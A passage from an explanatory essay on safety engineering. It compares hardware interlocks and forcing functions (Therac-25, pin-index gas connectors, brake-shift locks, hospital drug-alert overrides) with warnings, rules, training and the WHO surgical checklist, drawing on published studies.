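Where managers tolerated the defeating of safeguards, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 23% elsewhere, and they reported resulting accidents about twice as often. This is only a correlation, and companies with badly designed machines may both tolerate more defeating and have more accidents. Still, it suggests that how well an engineering control works can depend on the rules and habits around it.

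### The Therac-25 accidents

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the manufacturer of the Therac-25, left the interlocks out of this computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died from the overdoses or their complications. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government files.

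The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong. The beam struck a metal target to produce X-rays, which then passed through a filter that weakened them and evened them out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The main danger was that the full-strength beam would fire with the turntable in the wrong position. Manufacturers had traditionally prevented this with electromechanical interlocks, and the earlier Therac-20 also had independent protective circuits. The Therac-20's computer was added for convenience, and the machine could run safely without it. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and decided not to duplicate all the old hardware.

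In March 1986 a radiation therapy operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the patient needed electrons. It was a common slip, and the operator corrected it within eight seconds. The software was setting magnets during those seconds and did not register the change. The turntable moved to the position for electrons, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. It also displayed a large underdose when the dose was enormous, because the dose sensors were not fail-safe and the concentrated beam had overwhelmed them.

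The machine classed the fault as a pause, so the operator could resume treatment by pressing "P" for proceed. The operator did so, and the beam hit the patient a second time. Pauses were routine, and a therapist at another clinic counted about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator had stopped reacting to them. This is habituation, in which the response to a signal weakens when the signal is repeated without consequence. In an earlier accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the operator had tried the treatment five times before the machine forced a full reset. Canadian regulators then asked AECL to remove the "P" option for dose-rate faults. AECL instead cut the permitted retries from five to three, which could not have helped in Tyler because the operator there pressed the key only once.

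Leveson and Turner regard the interface, including its cryptic messages, as a side issue, and the timing of the Tyler overdose supports their view. Later simulations put that overdose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, compared with a usual treatment of about 200. Even a perfectly clear message would have appeared only after this first dose. It might have spared the patient the second dose, but only something that stopped the beam automatically could have prevented the first.

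The Therac-20 shows what a hardware interlock can do, because its software contained the same error as the Therac-25's. At a training center in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using the Therac-20, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, he traced the problem to the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment data. They were triggering the bug that had killed patients at Tyler, but the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Few accidents allow so close a comparison, although the machines differed in other ways too.

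In the final accident, in Yakima, Washington, the machine had a software interlock, but it failed. The program was supposed to check the turntable's position whenever a certain counter was not zero. The counter went up by one on each pass through the setup routine but could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator happened to press the "set" button during one of those passes. The patient, who should have received 86 rads, may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

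AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors altogether. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It replaced the switch arrangement and announced that safety had improved at least 100,000-fold. Hospital staff in Yakima later cited this claim as a reason they had not suspected the machine when an earlier patient developed strange burns. An estimated probability of failure on demand accounts only for the failures included in the analysis, and it may omit the most important ones because they are the hardest to count.

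AECL eventually restored hardware protection, adding a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software, and a separate sensor for the turntable's position. After a dose fault, the operator now had to re-enter the whole treatment. Some clinics had added their own protection before these repairs. Vancouver had installed an interlock that AECL called redundant, though the other users disagreed. Leveson and Turner conclude that software should never have sole responsibility for safety, partly because hardware tends to fail in fewer and more predictable ways. This lesson has spread only partly. In *The Therac-25*, a 2017 retrospective, Leveson points out that software often controls even the hardware backups that remain.

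## Forcing functions in interfaces and devices

Don Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) describes forcing functions as designs in which failure at one stage prevents the next step. A car, for example, won't start without the key, or the card or phone that has replaced it. AECL made Therac-25 operators re-enter the treatment after a dose fault, which made it much harder to carry on without thinking.

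### Interlocks, lock-ins and lockouts

Interlocks, one of three kinds of forcing function that Norman takes from safety engineering, make operations happen in the right order. Lathe doors can have them, and so do microwave ovens, where the interlock cuts the power the instant the door opens. The designer Dan Lockton points out that most cash machines use an interlock to hold back the money until the customer takes the card, so the customer is less likely to leave the card behind.

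A lock-in keeps an operation going, or keeps a person in a place, until a condition is met. A playpen is a literal lock-in. Norman's software example is the message that appears when someone closes a program with unsaved work. He uses the message as a shortcut by closing the program first and then saving when it appears. The message is a much weaker lock-in than a playpen because one click on "Don't save" discards the work.

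A lockout keeps people out of a dangerous place or prevents an event. People fleeing a fire tend to run down the stairs, past the ground floor and into the basement, where they can be trapped. American public buildings therefore often have a gate across the stairs at ground level. The pin in a fire extinguisher is also a lockout, because it prevents accidental discharge.

These names describe what a block is for, but not how strong it is. Anyone can open the gate on the stairs, for example. Norman praises it as a compromise, firm enough that people realize they are leaving the ground floor but not so annoying that they prop it open. The gate therefore works partly by getting people to notice something, as a warning does.

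### Mistake-proofing in factories

Shigeo Shingo, an engineer who helped develop Toyota's production system, made forcing functions part of a manufacturing method called poka-yoke, or "error proofing". A typical device is a plate whose asymmetrical screw holes let it fit in only one position. Poka-yoke devices check each part at the step where the error would happen. Inspecting only a sample of finished parts misses defects in the rest, while inspecting every part at the end is expensive and finds defects well after the step that caused them.

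Lean Enterprise Institute's *Poka Yoke* divides mistake-proofing devices into two types. A shutdown device stops the work, like a machine that won't start if the workpiece is in the wrong position. A warning device only signals the problem with a buzzer or a light. The institute calls shutdown devices the most powerful. The hierarchy of controls separates engineering controls from warnings in the same way, although the factories using these devices were trying to prevent defective parts as well as injuries.

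A signal can be enough when an error does little harm and is easy to notice. Norman put green dots beside the keyholes in an apartment complex to show which way to turn the key. Someone who ignores a dot and turns the key the wrong way notices at once and turns it the other way.

### Connectors that cannot be joined wrongly

An anesthesia machine can draw oxygen and nitrous oxide from small cylinders that look similar. A patient who gets pure nitrous oxide instead of oxygen can die within minutes. Labels and colors help, but countries have used different colors for the same gas, and a hurried person may not check them.

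The pin-index system uses shape instead. Each cylinder valve has two holes in positions assigned to its gas, and the bracket on the machine has two matching pins. Oxygen uses positions 2 and 5, and nitrous oxide uses 3 and 5. If someone puts a nitrous oxide cylinder on the oxygen bracket, the pin at position 2 hits solid metal and the valve cannot seal. Nobody has to remember to use the system, and it needs no sensor, controller or power supply, so it avoids most of the faults that can disable the interlock on a lathe door.

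The pin-index system can still fail if a pin breaks off or if someone fits extra sealing washers that hold the valve clear of the pins. It also can't prevent the use of an oxygen cylinder that the supplier filled with the wrong gas, because the valve's holes still match the pins. This is one reason anesthesia machines also measure the oxygen they deliver.

Most of the danger comes from connectors that fit too many things. For decades hospitals used the same small fitting, the Luer connector, on intravenous lines, feeding tubes and spinal needles, so a nurse could connect liquid food to a vein. A newer family of international standards, ISO 80369, gives several of these uses their own connector shapes. A hospital that adopts them has to replace syringes and tubing together, and any adapter that joins the old shape to the new one makes the error possible again. Shape also can't prevent mix-ups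 when one tool must be used for many substances. An ordinary syringe can draw up potassium chloride as easily as salt water, so hospitals had to remove the potassium chloride ampoules.

### The brake-shift interlock

In the 1980s, many American drivers reported that a car with an automatic transmission had accelerated suddenly from a standstill while they were pressing the brake. The Audi 5000 was the best-known case, with 586 reported accidents per 100,000 cars from the 1978 to 1987 model years. Wolfgang Reinhart of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed the evidence in a paper for NHTSA's *Fourteenth International Technical Conference on Enhanced Safety of Vehicles* (1994). The worst accident on record happened in New York in April 1992, when a driver shifted a double-parked car into Drive and it ran into Washington Square Park at over 80 kilometers per hour,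 killing five people and injuring 26. The driver reported pressing the brake, but witnesses saw no brake lights, and the lights worked normally afterward.

NHTSA concluded that in most such cases the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. The error unfolds like this:

1. The driver means to put a foot on the brake but puts it on the accelerator. The car is in Park, so it doesn't move and the mistake goes unnoticed.
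2. The driver shifts into Drive or Reverse, and the car leaps.
3. Sure that the foot is on the brake, the driver pushes harder, which opens the throttle fully.
4. With the accelerator at the floor, the pedal feels as firm as a brake, so the driver keeps pushing until the car hits something. Investigators then find no fault.

Several facts fit this account. NHTSA received no such reports about cars with manual transmissions, which don't move off unless the driver has one foot on the clutch and the other on the accelerator. Tests showed that normal brakes will stop nearly any passenger car even at full throttle, so a mechanical explanation usually requires the engine and the brakes to fail at the same moment and then both recover.

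Audi responded with a shift lock, which holds the lever in Park until the driver presses the brake. Audi began fitting it to existing cars in August 1986, and by the 1992 model year about 79% of new automatic cars sold in the United States had a shift lock. With a working lock, a driver whose foot is only on the accelerator cannot shift out of Park. But a driver can still press both pedals at once, or brake correctly, shift, and then hit the wrong pedal a few seconds later.

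The remaining accidents follow this pattern. For 1991 and 1992 models, Reinhart reviewed 91 reports on cars without locks and 40 on cars with them. The accident began as the driver shifted out of Park in 70% of the reports on cars without locks, compared with 20% of those on cars with locks. In another 70% of the reports on cars with locks, the driver was not shifting when the accident began. The lock should have prevented the 20% as well, but some of these drivers may have shifted correctly and hit the wrong pedal just afterward, or misremembered the order of events.

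Accident rates were also lower in cars with locks.

| Model year | Reported accidents per 100,000 cars without locks | With locks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 21% lower |
| 1989 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 38% lower |
| 1990 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 53% lower |
| 1991 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 57% lower |
| 1992 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 76% lower |

Only cars in the same row can be compared, because older cars had been on the road longer. Even within a row, the cars with and without locks were mostly different models with different drivers, and owners reported accidents voluntarily. The small difference for 1988 probably understates the effect, because fewer than 2% of that year's cars had locks and these were models with unusually bad records. The Audi retrofit allows a closer comparison, since many of the same cars were driven first without a lock and then with one. A survey mailed to about 100,000 owners found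 2.8 times as many accidents per car without locks as with them. Audi was also repairing erratic idling in some of these cars, but accidents had clearly fallen before those repairs began.

NHTSA treats the drop as further evidence of pedal error, because a shift lock doesn't repair the engine or the brakes. But Belt (2025), in *NHTSAs 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*, argues that the agency was wrong to infer driver error in the Audi cases because the brakes worked normally afterward. The shift-lock figures don't rule out every mechanical fault, since a driver whose foot is already on the brake can also respond faster to a real engine surge. If the brakes had failed, however, making the driver press the pedal before shifting would have helped little.

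Other remedies looked weaker. Engineers could move the pedals farther apart, but a brake pedal set much higher than the accelerator takes longer to reach in an emergency. Instructors could teach drivers to brake before shifting, but many drivers believe they already do. When one manufacturer secretly filmed drivers' feet, many who said they had braked first had started to move the lever before their foot was fully on the brake. The lock works even when drivers don't know they are making this mistake, which a rule can't correct.

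### A drug alert that worked too well

The shift lock barely inconveniences drivers, because they should be pressing the brake anyway. Blocking a doctor's order is riskier, since the order may be right. In a randomized trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a block on ordering warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The hospital's pharmacists already phoned any clinician who ordered the pair, but some clinicians kept ordering the drugs together.

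Penn Medicine distinguishes a soft stop, which only issues an alert, from a hard stop, which blocks the order. The trial used a "nearly hard stop", which blocks the order unless the clinician uses a deliberately inconvenient workaround. In the system described by Strom and Schinnar (2011) in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, a window displayed a message that the computer could not process the order. To go ahead, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was for preventing one kind of pneumonia. Nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, took part from August 2006. Half got the new alert, and the other half continued with the pharmacists' phone calls.

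The researchers counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians met this standard after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the other group that would have triggered one. The share of orders that clinicians repeated was therefore roughly half as large with the alert, at about 43% rather than 86.5%. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians with the alert as 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds, not the probability. The ten-minute limit may have favored the alert, since a pharmacist's call could have come later and still changed the prescription.

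The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end. Even an inconvenient block apparently became somewhat less effective as people got used to it.

The hospital's ethics board at first hesitated to approve the trial because the alert seemed so certain to work that withholding it might be unethical. After about six months, the board stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot in the patients' records that the delays could have caused.

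The four patients were among only 52 whom the alerts had concerned. The trial couldn't establish how many bleeds the alert had prevented, so nobody knows whether it did more good than harm. The hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists, and about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, in some cases for good reason.

### When a block needs an override

A forcing function needs an override when some of the actions it blocks are right and delaying them could do harm. The balance can be written as a rough inequality. A block does more good than harm if

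**(1 − q) × s × H > q × d × D**

Here *q* is the share of blocked actions that were justified, *s* is the share of wrong actions the block prevents, and *H* is the average harm a wrong action would have done. The share of justified actions the block delays is *d*, and the average harm of a delay is *D*. Suppose the block prevents half of the wrong orders and delays half of the justified ones. If one blocked order in ten is justified, the block does more harm than good only if a delay is more than nine times as harmful as a wrong order. If half are justified, the block does more harm than good if a delay is any more harmful than a wrong order.

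The pin-index system needs no override, because no patient needs nitrous oxide from the oxygen inlet. A shift lock, however, occasionally blocks a justified move, as when a mechanic has to push a car with a dead battery. Many cars therefore have a small release near the lever, often under a cover that takes a tool to open, so that a mechanic can use it but a driver is unlikely to press it by accident.

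An override reduces the harm from delays, but the easier it is to use, the more wrong actions it lets through. Three other hospital studies show how much this can matter. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), a companion trial, tested an alert about warfarin and a group of common painkillers. Clinicians had to answer the alert but could easily dismiss it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a Shanghai hospital whose software had three levels of alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined a year of drug-allergy alerts at a hospital in Alabama.

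| Alert | What the prescriber had to do to go ahead | Orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, reminder | Nothing | 1% |
| Alabama, drug allergy | Pick a reason from a list | 1% |
| Pennsylvania, painkillers | Respond to the alert | 25% (28% with an ordinary passive alert) |
| Shanghai, warning | Type a reason, which a pharmacist might review | 54% |
| Pennsylvania, antibiotic | Phone the pharmacy or enter one accepted reason | 57% |
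| Shanghai, mandatory | Change the prescription | 97% |

The rows differ in their drugs, patients and definitions, so they don't measure the effect of the override alone. In Shanghai, one rule about the dose of a nasal spray, mostly for children, accounts for at least 11,000 of the roughly 37,000 prescriptions stopped at the warning level. Correcting a dose is easy, so doctors may have had little reason to object. The painkiller trial is the cleanest test of a required response because it randomly selected which clinicians had to give one, and it found that the requirement made no detectable difference.

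Alabama's alert paused the order until the prescriber responded, but prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 alerts, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Physicians told the researchers that they often expected the alert and picked a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default. A block that people can pass this way is a warning rather than a forcing function, because it protects a patient only if someone heeds the message.

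Many of those overrides were probably right. In 70% of the alerts the patient had already received the drug at some point, and only about 10% concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. Masud and colleagues estimate that software could suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts by checking for earlier doses. Writing such exceptions into the condition reduces *q* without making the override easier. The antibiotic alert did this to a small extent by accepting one kind of pneumonia as a reason, which clinicians gave for only seven alerts.

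Alerts that are easy to override can still help. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that 58 of them reported better prescribing. Only 8 of the 13 randomized trials found a benefit, however, and most of the 69 studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria.

Requiring a second person's review can make the safeguard on an override stronger, but only if that person has the time and authority to refuse. At the Shanghai hospital's warning level, the doctor's typed reason went to a pharmacist if one was online, and the prescription went through if the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists reviewed only about 1% of all flagged prescriptions. Doctors who disagreed with a pharmacist's refusal could type another reason, and in 58 of the 60 cases where they rejected the refusal, the prescription went out. A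 phone call to a pharmacist is harder to treat as a formality, but it can also delay a patient's care in the middle of the night.

If a device has no official override, people may improvise one, as they do with machine guards. A dead man's switch stops a train when the driver lets go of a spring-loaded control. Norman reports that some operators tied the control down or put a weight on the pedal. Designers responded with switches that need medium pressure, or repeated presses and releases, which a simple weight cannot provide.

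## Warnings, rules and training

A warning is a message about a hazard, and it protects people only if someone notices it, understands it and acts on it. A "stay alert" sign in a train cab doesn't help if the driver faints, whereas a dead man's switch still stops the train. Laughery and Wogalter regard rules and training as similar to warnings because all three work mostly by informing people and influencing what they do.

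### The stages a warning has to pass

In the 1990s the psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues developed the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model, which treats a warning as a message that can get lost along the way. A source, such as a manufacturer, sends the message through a channel, such as a label or a horn, to a receiver, the person at risk. Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue* lists the stages within the receiver in order: switching attention to the warning, keeping attention on it, comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and behavior. Poor lighting, other text on the label, other people and other aspects of the surroundings also affect this process.

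For a warning about harmful fumes on a can of wood sealant to work, the buyer has to notice it among the other print, read to the end and understand that it calls for an open window. The buyer must also believe that the fumes are dangerous in that particular room, and care enough to get up and open the window. Even a buyer who does all this is no safer if the window is painted shut.

With invented figures for each stage, the losses add up like this:

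| Stage | Chance of passing, for those who got this far | Share of all buyers left |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the warning | 0.9 | 90% |
| Reads it | 0.8 | 72% |
| Understands it | 0.9 | 65% |
| Believes it | 0.8 | 52% |
| Is willing and able to open the window | 0.7 | 36% |

Most people who reach a stage pass it, but only about 36% of buyers open the window, because 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.36. A label so bright that everybody notices it would raise the total only to 40%. Making the window easier to open, so that the last figure rises from 0.7 to 0.9, would raise it to 47%. Chemical companies assume that a person responds to an alarm 90% of the time. For buyers to comply at that rate, about 98% of those who reach each of the five stages would have to pass it.

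### How far the stages are independent

Multiplying the figures gives an exact result, even if the stages influence each other, as long as each figure covers only the people who passed the previous stage. The result can be wrong when researchers measure the stages separately, for example by testing whether one group notices a label and then handing the label to another group to test comprehension.

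Suppose 70% of people notice a label and 70% understand it when someone shows it to them. If the two are unrelated, 49% do both. But if half of the people are careful and have a 90% chance of noticing the label and the same chance of understanding it, while the other half are in a hurry and have a 50% chance of each, 53% do both, even though the averages are still 70%. Multiplying the averages can also give too high a figure. If the half who understand the label best are the half who notice it least, only 45% do both.

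Experienced users may be less likely to notice warnings. *On-product Warnings as Reminders* (Smith, 2010) reviews a study of signs beside swimming pools, in which people who had owned a pool longer were less likely to notice the sign. In another study, when people thought a household product was only slightly hazardous, they were less likely to look for a warning if the product was familiar (a correlation of −0.5). The researchers found no significant link with familiarity for pesticides and turpentine.

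People who already know about a hazard can also skip stages, because they don't have to read the label, only be reminded by it. Smith tested this by having people install computer memory, which static electricity can damage. The product manual explained the precautions, and some participants had more time with it than others. Some also found a warning label on the product. Compliance was higher among people who had longer with the manual and among those who had the label. The two effects added up, so the label apparently helped even people who had already learned of the hazard. A label with explicit instructions worked better than a general one.

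### Where people drop out

Many people never notice the warning. In 1977 Dorris and Purswell put warning labels on hammers and had people use them. The study is usually cited for the result that none of 100 participants noticed the label. Pepper (1989), in *Warning Signs*, concludes too generally from it that people ignore warnings on familiar objects, however severe the wording. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, cite a later experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning on a file cabinet they were using, which is also a familiar object. The results may differ because people look at the front of a cabinet when they open a drawer, but at the nail when they swing a hammer.

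McGrath (2011), in *The Role of Equipment Warning Labels in the Industrial Workplace*, studied how warning labels lose their effect at several stages in a real workshop. The 36 participants were university students who built stage sets using a table saw with several warning labels. They had 30 minutes of personal instruction, a 20-minute video and handouts, but nobody pointed out the labels. At the end of a three-month semester, McGrath asked what they remembered.

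- 23 students (64%) had noticed a label.
- 12 (33%) had also read it.
- 8 (22%) said they remembered it.
- 5 (14%) could recall any of its content, in each case the danger of cutting off a finger.

Only two students reported noticing more than one label. These are self-reports, and a poor memory for the label doesn't mean the students used the saw carelessly. None of them had an accident with it during the study, and they could have learned the same precautions from the instructor. Students who had worked in the shop for more than one semester were more likely to remember what a label said, which complicates the usual finding about familiarity.

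The master's thesis *The influence of position, highlighting, and imbedding on warning effectiveness* describes an experiment in which participants used a consumer product while an observer recorded whether they followed its warning. They then answered questions about whether they had noticed and read it. For every version of the label, fewer people read the warning than noticed it, and fewer still complied. The best version reached only 37% compliance. Moving the warning up or down the label and highlighting it made no detectable difference to compliance. Compliance fell when an unimportant sentence came before the critical one, because people stopped reading before they reached the critical sentence.

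Better writing can recover some of these losses. The University Record's *Product warning labels* describes experiments in which J. P. Frantz used a hidden camera to film people unclogging a sink with drain cleaner and sealing a wooden plant stand. When Frantz moved safety information from the warning section into the directions for use, the share of people who read it rose from 48% to 82%. Replacing "use in a well-ventilated area" with more explicit wording, such as "open a window", more than doubled compliance. With both changes, compliance was six times as high as with the commercial label. However, the thesis points to a possible drawback of moving the information. When the precaution was among the directions, more people read it and could recall it fully afterward but forgot to follow it at the time.

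Warnings can also fail because people don't understand them, particularly when they use symbols. Pepper cites a test in which about 4,000 consumers interpreted symbols for fire, poison, electricity and other hazards. Only 20% understood even the best signs under strict scoring, and 50% under lenient scoring. Miners did far better with symbols for mine safety, with 85% correctly interpreting 34 of 40 messages. An American standard for safety signs requires that 85% of the general population understand a symbol. An international standard requires 67%, so a third of the people who see a sign that meets it may not know what it means.

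People who understand a warning may still decide that following it is too much trouble. In *Warning compliance*, a thesis that Wogalter supervised, McKenna (1988) had people carry out a chemistry task with a written warning to wear a mask and gloves. Fewer complied when it took more effort. Compliance also rose when another person in the room followed the warning and fell when that person ignored it, whether the effort was large or small. Earlier experimenters had put warnings on a telephone, a copy machine, a drinking fountain and a doorway. According to Pepper, the warnings changed what office workers did, but compliance dropped sharply when it was inconvenient. According to *Why do people ignore warning labels?*, the engineer Mark Lehto found that only one of 54 people followed a glue label's advice to ventilate the room, although the glue smelled foul.

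Marc Green, a human factors consultant, says people disregard warnings because precautions slow down what they are trying to do. Someone using glue, for example, is trying to mend something, not to be safe. In *Safety Hierarchy*, Green adds that most people have seen many warnings but very few accidents, so they have learned to give warnings little attention. This habituation is especially strong with messages that keep appearing on a screen.

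The office experiment that Pepper describes is evidence that warnings can change behavior, although Pepper claims that no such evidence exists. In 1997 Eli Cox, Wogalter and two colleagues combined the results of earlier experiments and found that product warnings increase safe behavior on average. Even with such an increase, compliance can be low. If a label raises the share of people wearing gloves from 10% to 30%, its effect is large, but 70% still don't wear them.

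It is hard to know how well these experiments predict behavior at home or at work. Green argues on the website Visual Expert that participants are more alert than ordinary users, have no real goals and lose nothing by following a warning, which would make warnings look more effective than they are. Experiments could also underestimate warnings, since participants may assume that no researcher would hand them anything dangerous. Wogalter and colleagues acknowledge that very few warnings in actual use have been tested.

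### Rules and training

Following a safety rule involves most of the same stages as heeding a warning. The worker must have learned the rule, recognize the situation it covers, believe that it matters and have time to follow it. A rule is weaker than a warning in that often nothing at the scene brings it to mind, but it has the advantage that a supervisor can enforce it. Green notes that everybody obeys the speed limit when a police officer with a radar gun is in view. However, enforcement costs money, which reduces the main attraction of warnings and rules, their low cost.

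Training can improve understanding more than any label can. Wogalter and colleagues give the example of power plant operators, who have to know the response to a complicated fault beforehand because they could not work it out from the few words on an alarm panel.

The effect of training fades. People who learn cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) start losing the skill within months, although an American Heart Association course card is valid for two years. Training also has to start again with every new employee, whereas a machine guard protects new workers from their first day. If a factory with 100 workers trains everyone each January and replaces 30 of them at a steady rate over the year, the number of untrained workers averages about 15 and reaches nearly 30 by December.

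People who know a rule and agree with it may still break it under time pressure. In *Perceptions and protective experiences regarding reproductive hazards among operating room healthcare workers*, an interview study, staff described going without lead aprons, which protect against X-rays, because the start of an operation was too busy. One said that "many people just say 'forget it'". Even staff who wanted to insist on protection had to put the operation first. Surgeons also disliked a cutting instrument with a built-in tube that removed harmful smoke, so staff often cut the tube off, much as machine operators bypass guards. Health workers interviewed for *Understanding healthcare workers' experiences of face mask use in healthcare settings* likewise thought that people were less likely to follow mask rules in emergencies, when there may be no time to put on the right mask. Other reasons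 they gave for not following the rules were that the risk seemed low or that nobody could hear them on the phone.

Employers can make a rule easier to follow by keeping the equipment within reach, but this doesn't always help. The review *Factors affecting healthcare workers’ compliance with social and behavioural infection control measures* includes a study in which staff wore gloves and eye protection more often when these were available beside the patient. Keeping respirators, surgical masks and gowns there made no difference to how often staff wore them. A respirator takes longer to put on than gloves because it has to seal against the face, and it is uncomfortable to wear for hours, so having to fetch one may be only a minor reason staff don't wear it.

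Making a written rule more conspicuous can backfire. Vital Record's *Use of alert icons shown to worsen worker adherence to hazard statements* reports two studies in which Camille Peres and colleagues at Texas A&M University added alert icons to the hazard statements in written work procedures. The icons did not make people follow the statements more often, and they worsened performance.

### The surgical checklist

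The World Health Organization's surgical checklist, a single page of 19 items, may be the best case for an administrative control, though nothing physically prevents a surgeon from cutting without it. The team stops to go through it aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checking that antibiotics were given in time, and counting the sponges and needles.

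The checklist avoids several weaknesses of ordinary rules. Staff don't have to remember the steps, because someone reads them out when they apply. Each pause takes only a minute or two, so complying adds little work. Because the whole team takes part, colleagues may notice if one person forgets an item.

In 2009 the surgeons Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande and their colleagues reported that deaths fell by almost half after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. Their study covered nearly 7,700 patients. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found almost no change when they compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. A Norwegian trial by Arvid Haugen and colleagues, published in 2015, had a stronger design than either study because it introduced the checklist to five surgical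 specialties in random order.

| Study | Deaths before and after | Complications before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide (2009) | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Ontario (2014) | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Norway (2015) | 1.6% to 1.0% | 19.9% to 11.5% |

The studies counted complications differently, so only the change within each row is informative. The fall in deaths was not statistically significant in Ontario or Norway, but the fall in complications in Norway was. The Ontario result doesn't rule out a useful effect, because its margin of error runs from about 20% lower odds of death to 3% higher.

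Several things may explain the gap. The 2009 study had no control group, so other improvements at the eight hospitals may have contributed to its result. Its hospitals had also volunteered and received help with introducing the checklist, whereas Ontario's hospitals had to publish their compliance rates, which they reported as about 98%. It is much easier for a hospital to require a ticked form than to make a tired team stop and listen to each item. Even in the 2009 study, the share of patients who received all six safety measures that the researchers tracked rose only from 34% to 57%.

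I would not read the Ontario figures as proof that the checklist fails.

The Norwegian trial is good evidence that it can prevent complications when teams use it. Its effect elsewhere depends on what each team does before each operation, which a new manager or a crowded schedule can change.

### What warnings are for

A warning may be the best protection left when a hazard is essential to a product, and it can also cover any danger that remains after a design change. Laughery and Wogalter recommend hanging a sign on the fence around a power station, since the fence keeps most people out and a would-be climber can read on the sign why the fence is there. They think warnings should complement a safer design and never replace it.

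Warnings also let people make their own choices, including whether to use a product at all. A patient who reads about a drug's side effects may reasonably take the drug anyway. Such a warning should therefore be judged by whether the patient understood the risk before deciding, not by compliance, so clear writing matters more than alarming writing. Magat, Viscusi and Huber (1988), in *Consumer Processing of Hazard Warning Information*, studied 957 consumers and found that what they remembered about a product's hazards depended heavily on the amount and arrangement of information on the label.

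A warning can also be a stopgap while engineers work on a safer design. Gas water heaters used to have exposed pilot lights, which could ignite vapor from gasoline spilled nearby. According to In Compliance Magazine, the industry first put new warning labels on heaters and gasoline cans. Four years later it decided to keep the labels and also enclose the pilot light and move it higher. Manufacturers likewise made cigarette lighters harder to light because adults did not follow the instruction to keep them away from children.

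A warning can shift blame to the user without reducing the risk. In *Effects of Warnings on Responsibility Allocation*, Laughery and colleagues had people read about accidents with consumer products and divide the responsibility among the manufacturer, the retailer and the user. They assigned the user 41% to 68% of the responsibility when the product had no warning, and 76% to 94% when it had one. A manufacturer can therefore benefit from a warning even if hardly anyone follows it.

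A warning was a reasonable choice for the backyard transformer boxes, which could not have a door switch. After the accidents with children in the 1970s, manufacturers added a label with a character called "Mr. Ouch", which they had designed and tested to frighten small children. The label also advised parents who found a box open to keep their children away and call the power company. A lawyer writing about the case in In Compliance Magazine knows of no child hurt by a labeled box since the early 1980s and concludes that the label mostly worked.

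This is weak evidence because the manufacturers made the boxes harder to open at about the same time, and a child who can't get in is safe with or without a label. The lawyer also suggests that the label may have prompted power company workers to lock up after maintenance, which would have protected children without frightening them. There is no count of earlier accidents per box to compare with, and one lawyer may not hear of every injury. A better test would have compared boxes that had only the stronger lock with boxes that had both the lock and the label, and recorded how often children tried to get in.

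## Whether the evidence supports the ranking

NIOSH presents the hierarchy of controls as an order based on "general effectiveness". Critics object that safety professionals agreed on the order without testing it. The engineer Ralph Barnett, an early supporter of the hierarchy, called it an important tool but one "born out of consensus, not research" in a 1985 passage that In Compliance Magazine quotes. He made the same argument with D. B. Brickman in 1986, and alone in 2020 after surveying published safety hierarchies.

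Barnett's counterexample is a complicated machine, such as a car or an aircraft, with hundreds of hazards that nobody can remove or guard. A designer who followed the hierarchy correctly would warn about each one, but nobody would read so many warnings, so all of them would be useless. This is a good objection to treating the hierarchy as a step-by-step procedure, but it isn't evidence that warnings work as well as guards.

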